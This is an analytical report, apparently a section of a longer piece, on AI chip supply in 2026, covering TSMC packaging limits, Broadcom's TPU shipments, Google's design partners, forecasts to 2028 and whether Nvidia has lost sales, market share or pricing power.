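| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
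| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |

Packaging can't start until the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) arrives, so a shortage leaves finished processors waiting. The HBM market roughly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. At $15 per gigabyte, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, the 192 gigabytes in an Ironwood TPU cost about $2,900, more than half of the chip's production cost. TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs compete for HBM even when they use different types, because memory makers have to divide their production between them.

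Finally, the chips need racks, a building and electricity. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that the company "can ship significantly more" but that he wasn't sure customers could install the chips in time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Memory shortages and late buildings can both delay installation. Broadcom also faces a shortage of substrates, the small boards that carry packaged chips, and hopes to ease it with a plant in Singapore in fiscal 2027.

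Tan expected to ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors over two years but said this didn't mean customers would have all 30 gigawatts running by then. At Broadcom's estimate of $20–30 billion per gigawatt, $350 billion pays for only about 12 to 18 gigawatts. The two figures may not cover exactly the same equipment, but the difference suggests that much of the planned capacity will arrive later.

### How much capacity does each company get?

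Nvidia and Broadcom are the two largest customers for CoWoS, and most of Broadcom's share goes to TPUs. The research firm TrendForce expects that share to rise from 13% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, according to *谷歌牵手Marvell扩军TPU，北美AI芯片股权网愈织愈密* (郑, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

Broadcom can gain share without reducing Nvidia's supply, because total capacity is growing too. If capacity rises steadily between the midpoints in the table, TSMC could package about 645,000 wafers in 2025 and 1.02 million in 2026. Broadcom's part would grow from about 84,000 wafers to 224,000, or 2.7 times as many. The supply for all other customers, including Nvidia, would grow 42%, from 561,000 wafers to 796,000. But if Broadcom's share had stayed at 13%, the others would have had about 887,000 in 2026, so on these estimates the growth of TPUs leaves them with about a tenth less packaging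 than they could have had.

Nvidia keeps its priority with suppliers by committing to purchases early. It had almost $100 billion of advance purchase commitments by April 2026, according to its filings. If all of that went into products sold at Nvidia's 75% gross margin, it would support about $400 billion of sales, or roughly a year and a half of revenue at the pace of its January quarter. Nvidia also held $21.4 billion of inventory in January, including $8.8 billion of finished products.

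Broadcom has also reserved supply. Tan said in March that it had secured everything it needed for more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue in 2027, according to SiliconANGLE. This makes the capacity for Anthropic's first large deliveries more credible, but limits how far Broadcom and Nvidia can expand at each other's expense before 2028.

CoWoS capacity increased almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, which supports Huang's view that no bottleneck in chip supply lasts more than two or three years. But AI chips were still scarce in late 2026 because demand had grown too. Removing one bottleneck therefore may not end the shortage, especially if the next one is electricity.

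### How many TPUs does Broadcom ship?

Venkat Somala and Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in computing power across all AI chips sold at about 2.5 times a year, which works out to 26% a quarter.

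The average TPU in these shipments equaled about 2.5 H100s, up from about 2.1 the quarter before. An Ironwood equals only 2.3, so the shipments probably included some of the newer TPU 8i, which Broadcom had started to ship in volume by early August. The figures are too rounded to work out how many.

Google doesn't publish its TPU volumes, so Epoch AI works backwards from Broadcom's revenue. A simplified version of its method has four steps:

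1. Start with Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue, which was $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August, according to CFi.CN's *谷歌砍博通2027年AI芯片大单 增长前景承压* (2026).
2. Remove networking products. Tan said custom chips made up 73% of the total, which leaves $12.2 billion.
3. Remove the custom chips that aren't TPUs. The bank HSBC estimated Google's share at 78% for 2026, which leaves $9.5 billion.
4. Divide by the price of a chip. Epoch AI's middle estimate for Ironwood is $12,000, which gives about 790,000 chips.

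The close match with 800,000 is partly luck. Broadcom's fiscal quarter ended two months before the calendar quarter that Epoch AI estimated, and Broadcom expected its AI revenue to rise to $21.7 billion in its next fiscal quarter. Newer chips may also cost more than Ironwood.

Price is one of the largest uncertainties. Epoch AI thinks an Ironwood chip could cost from $9,800 to $14,700, which would put the total between 970,000 chips at the lowest price and 650,000 at the highest. Epoch AI also has to estimate how many chips of each generation Broadcom made, and it relies heavily on conversations with experts to do so. It repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports the median result.

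A typical Epoch AI range for the third quarter would be about 530,000 to 1.2 million chips. The growth rate is probably more reliable than the total, because an error in, for example, Google's estimated share of Broadcom's revenue would affect both quarters similarly. Epoch AI counts chips when Broadcom delivers them, and customers may take months to install them.

Nvidia still ships far more. The financial firm Fubon estimates that Nvidia will supply 8.2 million data-centre GPUs in 2026, or about two million a quarter, according to TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026). If each had the 8-bit speed of a Blackwell, a quarter's supply would equal about 5 million H100s, and Broadcom's TPUs would supply about 40% as much computing power as Nvidia's GPUs. The true percentage is probably lower, because Nvidia's sales were growing during the year and its newest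 GPUs are faster than Blackwell.

### More design partners, mostly the same factories

Google no longer relies on Broadcom alone to turn its TPU designs into chips. It also works with MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors, and in August 2026 it signed several agreements with the American chip company Marvell.

Accounts conflict on which partner designed which of the eighth-generation chips. The Next Web and Counterpoint Research credit Broadcom with the training chip, TPU 8t, and MediaTek with the inference chip, TPU 8i. But Broadcom's Tan said in September that the company was shipping TPU 8i, and the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo attributes TPU 8t to MediaTek. Broadcom should know which chip it sells, so it almost certainly designed TPU 8i, and MediaTek designed TPU 8t.

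MediaTek charges less than Broadcom, which Epoch AI estimates earns a gross margin of around 60% on TPUs. If another partner accepted 40%, for example, Google would pay a third less for a chip that costs the same to make. Savings like that would explain why Google accepts the extra work of managing several partners.

A second partner can also cause delays. MediaTek's chip fell several months behind in 2025 because the first finished design failed, according to the investment newsletter fundaai. The newsletter expected shipments of 400,000 chips in 2026. Counterpoint Research put the delay at about a year.

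The Marvell agreements cover inference chips as well as controllers for storage, networking and memory. As 郑 explains, Marvell also gave Google a warrant, which lets it buy up to 58.97 million Marvell shares at a fixed price of $206.58 each. About 1.4 million of these shares become available during the first year, and most of the rest become available in blocks, one for every $500 million of revenue from custom products. If Marvell's share price rises above $206.58, Google earns a kind of rebate on its orders.

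Google would have to spend $120 billion with Marvell by Marvell's fiscal 2033, or about $18 billion a year, to unlock all 240 blocks. That would be large compared with Broadcom's expected AI revenue of $58 billion in fiscal 2026, but Google hasn't promised to spend that much. On the day of the announcement, Marvell's shares rose 9.85% and Broadcom's fell 4.61%. William Kerwin, an analyst at Morningstar, called the deal a huge win for Marvell but thought Google wanted more suppliers to support its growth, not a replacement for Broadcom.

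Kerwin is probably right for the next few years. Counterpoint Research expected Broadcom to keep 60% of the market for designing custom AI server chips in 2027, despite competition from MediaTek. But it made that forecast in January, when it also expected Marvell's share to fall to 8%, and the August agreements make both numbers less certain.

Competition between design partners can therefore help TPUs and hurt Broadcom. Google gets lower prices, more engineers working on its chips and some protection if one partner is late. The savings could make TPUs more competitive with Nvidia's GPUs, even as Broadcom earns less per TPU. Investors who treat Broadcom's share price as a measure of the TPU's success could easily misread bad news for Broadcom as bad news for TPUs.

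But adding design partners doesn't increase manufacturing capacity. MediaTek still needs CoWoS packaging from TSMC, and fundaai thought the expected supply would support about 2.5 million of MediaTek's TPUs in 2027, while Google and MediaTek wanted enough for 4–5 million. If TSMC gives them the extra capacity, another customer will have to wait, possibly Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom's own TPU business.

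Intel could add packaging capacity because it has its own plants. Fubon's analysts doubt that TSMC alone can meet Google's demand, and TechSpot cites reports that Intel has won orders for millions of TPUs after Google tested its packaging. TechSpot labels its article a rumour, so the size of the orders is uncertain. Designs for Intel's packaging aren't directly compatible with TSMC's, so Google can't simply move a finished design from one to the other when CoWoS is full. Intel's packaging also wouldn't relieve the first bottleneck if TSMC still made the processors.

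### Will TPUs outnumber Nvidia's GPUs by 2028?

Counterpoint Research predicted in January that shipments of custom AI server chips would pass 15 million in 2028 and overtake data-centre GPUs. That total includes chips from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others. The firm expected Google's share to fall from 64% in 2024 to 52% in 2027. If Google kept 52% in 2028, it would ship about 7.8 million TPUs, well short of Nvidia's shipments.

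Fubon's July forecast is much bolder. It expects Google to at least match Nvidia, and possibly pass it, even without the other companies' chips. Three more forecasts cover only Google's TPUs. Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, expects fairly gradual growth, while in April The Next Web reported a much steeper rise. Duprey (2026), in *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*, reports a 2027 figure between those two.

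| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs, Peddie | about 4 million | 5 million | 7 million |
| TPUs, The Next Web | 4.3 million | 10 million | more than 35 million |
| TPUs, Duprey | not given | 8.8 million | not given |
| TPUs, Fubon | not given | not given | 12–15 million |
| Nvidia GPUs, Fubon | 8.2 million | not given | 12.4 million |

The Next Web's figure for 2028 is hard to believe. It is almost three times what Fubon expects Nvidia to sell and more than twice the 15 million that Counterpoint Research expected for all custom chips that year. Fubon's analysts also doubted that TSMC alone could supply even 12–15 million TPUs.

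The forecasts for 2026 also look high. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million TPUs in the second and third quarters combined. To reach 4.3 million for the year, Google would need another 3 million from the first and fourth quarters, including whatever MediaTek delivers. Shipping 8.8 million in 2027 would require an average of 2.2 million a quarter, almost three times the rate in the third quarter of 2026.

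Even then, Anthropic's order could keep supply tight. Broadcom expects to provide Anthropic with 5 gigawatts of TPUs for 2027. At Ironwood's density of about 920 chips per megawatt, that is 4.6 million chips, or just over half of Duprey's forecast of 8.8 million and nearly all of Peddie's forecast of 5 million. Newer chips may draw more power each, which would lower the number Anthropic needs. Even so, Google can't fill this order, meet its own needs and sell to many other companies unless production grows about as fast as in the higher forecasts.

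### Why counting chips is misleading

Chip counts are hard to compare because a chip can be anything from a small inference processor to a package with several large processors inside. Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs, but he counted the two processors in each package separately. Epoch AI counts the same shipments as three million GPUs.

For the generation on sale when Broadcom announced the deal, chip counts were a reasonable guide. A million Ironwoods have about the same peak 8-bit speed as 920,000 Blackwells, on the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). But the next generation is very different. Suppose Google received 12 million TPU 8i chips in a year when Nvidia sold 8 million Rubin GPUs:

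| | TPU 8i | Rubin | TPU total as a share of Rubin total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 12 million | 8 million | 150% |
| Peak 4-bit speed per chip | 10.1 petaflops | 35 petaflops | |
| Total peak 4-bit speed | 121 million petaflops | 280 million petaflops | 43% |
| Memory speed per chip | 8.6 TB/s | 22 TB/s | |
| Total memory speed | 103 million TB/s | 176 million TB/s | 59% |

Google would have 50% more chips than Nvidia but less than half the arithmetic capacity and about three fifths of the memory speed. Tan told analysts that TPU 8i matches or beats Rubin. He may have meant particular kinds of work or whole systems, since the single-chip specifications don't support the claim.

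The same problem affects Counterpoint Research's total for custom chips. Epoch AI rates Amazon's Trainium2 at about two thirds of the computing power of an H100, or roughly a quarter of a Blackwell's. A company that shipped twice as many Trainium2s as Nvidia ships Blackwells would therefore supply only about half as much computing power.

Fubon's 2028 forecast is for the ninth-generation TPU, which will have four processors in each package and should be much more powerful than today's TPUs. If Google gets 15 million of them and Nvidia sells 12.4 million GPUs, each TPU would need to be 83% as powerful as the average Nvidia GPU for their total computing power to match. At 12 million TPUs, each would need to be slightly more powerful than a GPU, while at The Next Web's figure of 35 million, each would need about 35% of a GPU's power. Today TPU 8t has 36% of Rubin's peak 4-bit speed, and Nvidia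 will have newer chips by 2028.

Google could still take business from Nvidia without matching its total output, because many customers care more about cost than speed per chip. But Fubon also expects Nvidia's shipments to grow by about half between 2026 and 2028. Tom's Hardware described the forecast as "not necessarily a problem for Nvidia" (Shilov, 2026, *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*), which is fair as long as demand keeps up with both companies' production.

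### Google's reported cut for 2027

On 20 November 2026, Kuo reported that Google had cut about a million Broadcom-designed TPU 8i chips from its 2027 plans, according to Eastmoney's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026). Kuo works for TF International Securities and bases his reports on checks with suppliers. Most of the cut is to the more expensive 8i Max. Google also plans to take more of the MediaTek-designed TPU 8t, but hasn't settled the details.

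Kuo's 20% cut applies to the 8i series, although the headline of Sina's *郭明錤：谷歌将明年博通设计TPU出货量下调20%，计划增加联发科份额* (2026) describes it as a cut in Broadcom-designed TPUs. The cut implies that Google had planned about 5 million 8i chips and now plans about 4 million. If MediaTek supplies 2.5–5 million TPUs, as fundaai's figures suggest, Google would still receive about 6.5–9 million in 2027, much more than in 2026. The top of that range is close to Duprey's 8.8 million.

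Sina attributes the change to limited supplies of both chips and data-centre power. Google has said repeatedly in recent months that developing its most advanced models comes first, which fits a move from inference chips to training chips. If Sina is right, Google can't deploy as many TPUs as it would like and has to choose between training models and serving users, even though it has its own chip. The cut would then not be evidence of weak demand for TPUs.

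Broadcom's shares fell about 12% in one day, which CFi.CN blames mainly on the report. At Ironwood's estimated price of $12,000, a million chips would bring in $12 billion, about a tenth of the $115 billion of AI chip revenue that Broadcom expects in fiscal 2027. The loss would be larger at the 8i Max's higher price, unless Broadcom can sell the capacity to another customer. Broadcom's next forecast is due on 9 December.

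## Has Nvidia lost sales, market share or pricing power since April 2026?

Nvidia hasn't lost sales since April 2026. Its quarterly revenue rose 70% between the January and October quarters, to $115.8 billion. It has probably lost some market share, because sales of TPUs and other custom chips grew faster from a much smaller base. Its gross margin stayed close to 75%. Nvidia expects the margin to fall to 71–72% in the current quarter, but rising costs explain that better than competition does. These results can't measure the April deal's effect, because Anthropic's new TPU capacity only starts in 2027.

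### Nvidia's revenue

The April and July figures come from the results Nvidia (2026) published in August, and the October figures come from those it published on 17 November. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) summarises the forecast for the current quarter.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Data-centre revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | $68.1 billion | about $62 billion | about 75% |
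| 26 April 2026 | $81.6 billion | about $75 billion | 74.9% |
| 26 July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion | 75.0% |
| 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | 74.8% |
| 31 January 2027 (forecast) | about $130 billion | not given | 71–72% |

All the data-centre growth in the October quarter came from one new product, Vera Rubin. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that it brought in about $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. Without it, data-centre revenue would have been about $88 billion, slightly less than in the July quarter. Nvidia had to split its limited factory capacity between Vera Rubin and the older Blackwell chips, so the dip isn't a sign of weak demand for Blackwell.

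Nvidia's revenue forecast of $130 billion looks like 12% growth, but the current quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Revenue per week would rise only 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. But Nvidia tends to forecast cautiously. It beat its $108 billion forecast for the October quarter by 7%.

Nvidia raised its revenue growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, from 70% to 75%. If the current quarter goes as planned, fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion, and 75% growth would take it to about $740 billion. Investors had wondered whether Nvidia would drop the earlier forecast after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November over his personal conduct (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). The October quarter had already ended, so his departure can't have affected its results. But it caused a week-long slide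 in Nvidia's shares, so the November share price is useless as a measure of competition from TPUs.

Nvidia has clearly lost business in China, but not to Google. Almost five months before the TPU deal, finance chief Colette Kress said in *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025) that large Chinese orders had failed to arrive because of geopolitics and stronger local competition. Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China.

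### Broadcom's AI revenue

Broadcom's AI chip business is far smaller than Nvidia's but growing faster. In the quarter to 2 August its AI revenue was $16.7 billion, up 221% in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026). Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion for the following quarter, up 236% from a year earlier. It expects about $58 billion for fiscal 2026, $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028. Broadcom is due to report its fiscal fourth quarter after US markets close on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Results Put AI Demand and Capacity to the Test* (2026).

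Broadcom's fiscal 2027 began in November 2026, while Nvidia's fiscal 2027 ends in January 2027. Nvidia's fiscal 2028 therefore overlaps mostly with Broadcom's fiscal 2027, and the two companies' fiscal 2028 figures cover periods about nine months apart. Their quarters are easier to match because they end within about a week of each other.

| | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
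| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | about $41 billion | $89.0 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Broadcom's AI revenue | about $5 billion | $16.7 billion | $21.7 billion (forecast) |
| Nvidia's part of the two combined | 89% | 84% | 83% |

By this measure, Nvidia's share fell by about five percentage points in the year to summer 2026. Its revenue still grew by $48 billion over that year, while Broadcom's grew by less than $12 billion.

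Broadcom's targets don't imply that it will gain much more market share in 2027. Although $115 billion is twice its expected revenue for fiscal 2026, much of that growth has already happened. The target is only 32% above four times its $21.7 billion quarterly forecast, while Nvidia's $740 billion is 60% above four times its October-quarter revenue. Nvidia's fiscal year ends three months later, which explains much of the difference but probably not all of it. Broadcom's sales would have to double again in fiscal 2028 for its share to rise sharply.

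Comparing revenue also understates how much computing TPUs provide relative to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's revenue covers whole racks, while Broadcom's covers only the parts of a TPU system that it sells and excludes Google's design work and rental income. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company doesn't supply memory to its customers, according to Millward. If he was including high-bandwidth memory, Broadcom's revenue leaves out one of the most expensive parts of a TPU.

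TPUs probably brought Broadcom about $9.5 billion in the August quarter, roughly an eighth of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in its July quarter. But by the rough estimate from shipments, Broadcom's TPUs supplied up to 40% as much computing power as Nvidia's GPUs in the third calendar quarter. So a dollar of Broadcom's TPU revenue represents far more computing power than a dollar of Nvidia's computing revenue.

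Other parts of Broadcom's AI revenue have little to do with TPUs. About 27% of it comes from networking products, including switches that connect Nvidia's GPUs, so those sales can rise because Nvidia is doing well. Broadcom also makes custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. These compete with Nvidia's GPUs, but their success wouldn't show that companies want TPUs.

### Share of computing power

A company can double its sales and still lose share if the market grows faster. Suppose Nvidia supplies 6 million of the 10 million H100-equivalents sold in one year. If the market grows to 25 million the next year and Nvidia doubles its supply to 12 million, its share falls from 60% to 48%.

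Newer chips do more computing per dollar, so the computing power Nvidia sells grows faster than its revenue. The doubling of its revenue in the year to October therefore doesn't mean that its share of computing power fell to 48%. If Rubin's 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed, it is about 3.5 times Blackwell's, while Rubin costs about 1.5 times as much per hour. If chip prices rise in proportion to hourly costs, the $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales provides as much computing as about $46 billion of Blackwell. On these assumptions, the computing power Nvidia sold rose by about 50% in the October quarter, while its data-centre revenue rose by 21%.

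The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third calendar quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents, so TPUs seem to have gained share even if Nvidia's shipments grew by 50%. If Nvidia sold about 5 million H100-equivalents that quarter, its share of the two companies' combined total fell to about 71%, from about 77% if its shipments grew by 50% or about 81% if they grew by 21%.

This rough calculation covers a single quarter in which both companies were introducing new chips. The periods don't match exactly, because Nvidia's quarter ended in late October. Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming sales are steady within each quarter, which spreads a sudden jump over a longer period. Its ranges are wide enough that the shift could be considerably larger or smaller. The total leaves out Amazon's Trainium, AMD's GPUs and TPUs from MediaTek, so Nvidia's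 share of the whole market is lower than its share of the two companies' combined total.

If custom chips were replacing GPUs, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers should weaken first, because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all have their own chips. In the October quarter, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products, according to secwatch.observer. Everyone else, including neoclouds and ordinary businesses, bought $47.5 billion, up 195% in a year. The totals imply that sales to hyperscalers grew about 71%, and that their share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from 69% to 56%.

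That pattern fits a gradual move to custom chips, but another likely cause is that hyperscalers such as Microsoft also rent GPUs from neoclouds, and Nvidia records those sales under the neocloud. The pattern reversed in the latest quarter, when sales to hyperscalers rose 23% from the quarter before and sales to the others rose 18%, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese financial site's translated summary of Nvidia's November earnings call. If hyperscalers are replacing GPUs with their own chips, they aren't yet doing it fast enough to stop their Nvidia purchases from growing.

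Kress also said on the call that the leading AI laboratories would contribute about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue this fiscal year. That comes to nearly $60 billion, and it matters because laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI are among the customers best able to switch. If the 15% includes GPUs the laboratories rent from cloud companies, Nvidia depends on them much less than Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Huang in April. But Kress may have counted only GPUs that Nvidia sells for the laboratories' own data centres, which would leave out most of Anthropic's Nvidia computing because Anthropic has mainly rented it.

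### Why is Nvidia's gross margin falling?

If TPUs were forcing Nvidia to cut prices, its gross margin should fall. The margin barely changed in the three quarters since January, and in October it was higher than the 74.0% Nvidia had forecast. Nvidia now expects it to drop to 71–72% this quarter, which the company calls the low point. It doesn't expect a return to 75% next year, and its forecast for fiscal 2028 is 72–73%, according to Eastmoney.

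A drop in gross margin can come from lower prices or higher costs. Nvidia spent $25.20 making its products for every $100 of sales in October, and it would spend $28.50 at the midpoint of the new forecast.

| What changes | Price | Cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (October quarter) | $100.00 | $25.20 | 74.8% |
| Nvidia cuts its price by 12% | $88.40 | $25.20 | 71.5% |
| Costs rise 13% and the price stays the same | $100.00 | $28.50 | 71.5% |
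| Costs rise 13% and Nvidia adds only the extra cost to the price | $103.30 | $28.50 | 72.4% |
| Costs rise 13% and so does the price | $113.10 | $28.50 | 74.8% |

The evidence favours higher costs. Shilov reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) mentions memory costs and notes that Nvidia's racks combine parts with different cost structures. Kress warned of rising input costs in November 2025, when Nvidia was trying to hold its margin in the mid-seventies. Nvidia would also be unlikely to raise its growth forecast if it were cutting prices to keep customers.

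Nvidia doesn't publish an average price for its Vera Rubin racks, so outsiders can't directly check whether it has lost pricing power. The best available guide is the price of renting its GPUs. Kress said that some customers renewing long contracts for Hopper GPUs were paying up to twice the original price, and that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch. These are Nvidia's figures and the first is a maximum, but rents wouldn't rise this much if TPUs had already ended the shortage. Cloud companies that can charge more for the same GPU have little reason to demand a discount from Nvidia.

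The forecast for fiscal 2028 does suggest some limit to Nvidia's pricing power. A margin of 72–73% is about what Nvidia would earn if its costs rose by 13% and it raised prices only enough to cover the increase. To return to 74.8%, it would have to raise prices by the full 13%. Nvidia may be limiting its price increases because customers could buy TPUs instead, or because their budgets are limited. The margin forecast fits both explanations.

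The margin would still be high by Nvidia's recent standards. Nvidia reported an average margin of 71.3% for fiscal 2026, before the April deal. Without a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a GPU that Nvidia made for China, that average would have been about two points higher, slightly above the new forecast.

Millward reports that Broadcom's growing custom-chip business is pulling down its gross margin too, because those chips earn lower margins than its other products. Tan told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin" and look at operating margin, which also accounts for research and overheads. Because a fast-growing chip business can lower the seller's margin, Nvidia's lower margin forecast alone doesn't prove that it is losing to TPUs.

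### Discounts that gross margin leaves out

Nvidia can also help a customer by buying its shares, guaranteeing its debts or giving it longer to pay. None of these lowers gross margin, even when it works like a discount. Patel and colleagues argued that Nvidia's investment in OpenAI worked like one.

In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion, or 24% of its revenue, on shares in other companies, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. At most part of this spending is a discount to customers, because not every company Nvidia invests in is a customer and the shares have value. Nvidia recorded gains of $23.7 billion on its shareholdings in those six months, so the investments have so far added to its profits.

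Customers' unpaid bills also rose from about 45 days of sales in April to about 60 days, or $63.1 billion, at the end of July. Nvidia may have offered easier credit, or it may only have delivered more of its chips late in the quarter.

By October Nvidia's guarantees totalled $118 billion, according to 东方财富网. Shilov puts its combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Nvidia said in August that it was working with six investment firms, including Blackstone and KKR, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. The companies had not yet signed final agreements.

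Some of this support looks like a response to competition, especially the credit support for OpenAI's Ohio site, which Nvidia agreed to four months after Huang promised not to repeat his mistake with Anthropic. Broadcom is offering similar support for custom chips. Its finance chief, Amie Thuener, told analysts in September that it was working with Apollo and Blackstone on more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. But Nvidia would probably have had to offer some finance even without TPUs, because many neoclouds can't afford racks of GPUs on their own.

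Kress said on the November call that Nvidia charges all customers the same prices and gives priority to those with finished sites and funding. She was confident about future prices but did not rule out changing them in response to competition. Customers' overall costs can still differ, because Nvidia chooses which customers to invest in or guarantee. Competition from TPUs may therefore show up more in Nvidia's balance sheet than in its gross margin.

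### What Broadcom told analysts about GPUs

Broadcom has become much more direct about competing with Nvidia. On its September call, Tan said that Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, outperforms Grace Blackwell at inference and can run leading models at half the cost of a GPU. He also called it comparable to Vera Rubin on OpenAI's own workloads. He reasoned that a chip designed for one company's models will always beat a general-purpose one.

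Tan's claim is weaker than it sounds, because Broadcom sells the chip and he compared it on work it was built for. OpenAI also still plans to spend far more with Nvidia than anyone has reported for its custom chips. A chip that is cheaper for one job may not replace GPUs if OpenAI can't get enough of it or needs to do other work.

Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, argues that Nvidia's advantage has always been the systems, software and supply chain around its chips, rather than the chips themselves. Hyperscalers got Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. That is an advantage over a new design such as Jalapeño, but less of one over TPUs, because Google also develops its chips, networks and software together and has done so for more than a decade.

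### Why 2026 can't settle the question

Nvidia's last reported quarter ended in October 2026, and the 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from Anthropic's April deal start to arrive in 2027. The first Nvidia quarter that falls entirely after those deliveries begin will probably be February to April 2027. Broadcom is now filling Anthropic's earlier TPU orders, and in September Tan still hoped to speed up deliveries of Ironwood, according to Wheatley. The growth in Broadcom's 2026 revenue therefore shows that demand for TPUs was rising before the April deal.

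Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028 is more useful, because it covers almost the same months as the first year of those deliveries. Nvidia had known about the deal for seven months when it raised the forecast to 75%. Kress said the forecast takes account of demand, whether data centres will be ready and whether customers can raise the money. Nvidia evidently doesn't expect Anthropic's TPUs to hold back its sales much in 2027. But the forecast ends in January 2028, so it leaves out most of the year in which Broadcom expects its AI revenue to reach $230 billion.

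A shortage can also hide lost demand until supply catches up. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 GPUs and customers want 150. If TPUs take away 30 of those orders, customers still want 120, so Nvidia still sells all 100 and its revenue doesn't change. If Nvidia then expands production to 130, it sells only 120, whereas without TPUs it would have sold all 130.

During a shortage, TPUs can reduce Nvidia's sales only by taking factory capacity or memory that Nvidia would otherwise have used. Kress said that every large cloud company and neocloud Nvidia serves was using all its Nvidia computing capacity. The shortage hadn't ended by November, so Nvidia's strong sales are only weak evidence that TPUs don't threaten it.

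Nvidia is taking on more risk by committing to buy more from its suppliers. Those commitments rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, and Kress said that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. If all $390 billion went into products sold at a gross margin of 72.5%, Nvidia would need about $1.4 trillion of sales to use it up, nearly two years of revenue at the level it forecasts for fiscal 2028. The contracts help Nvidia keep factory capacity away from its rivals, but if customers move to TPUs faster than it expects, it may have to cut prices to use up what it has already agreed to buy.
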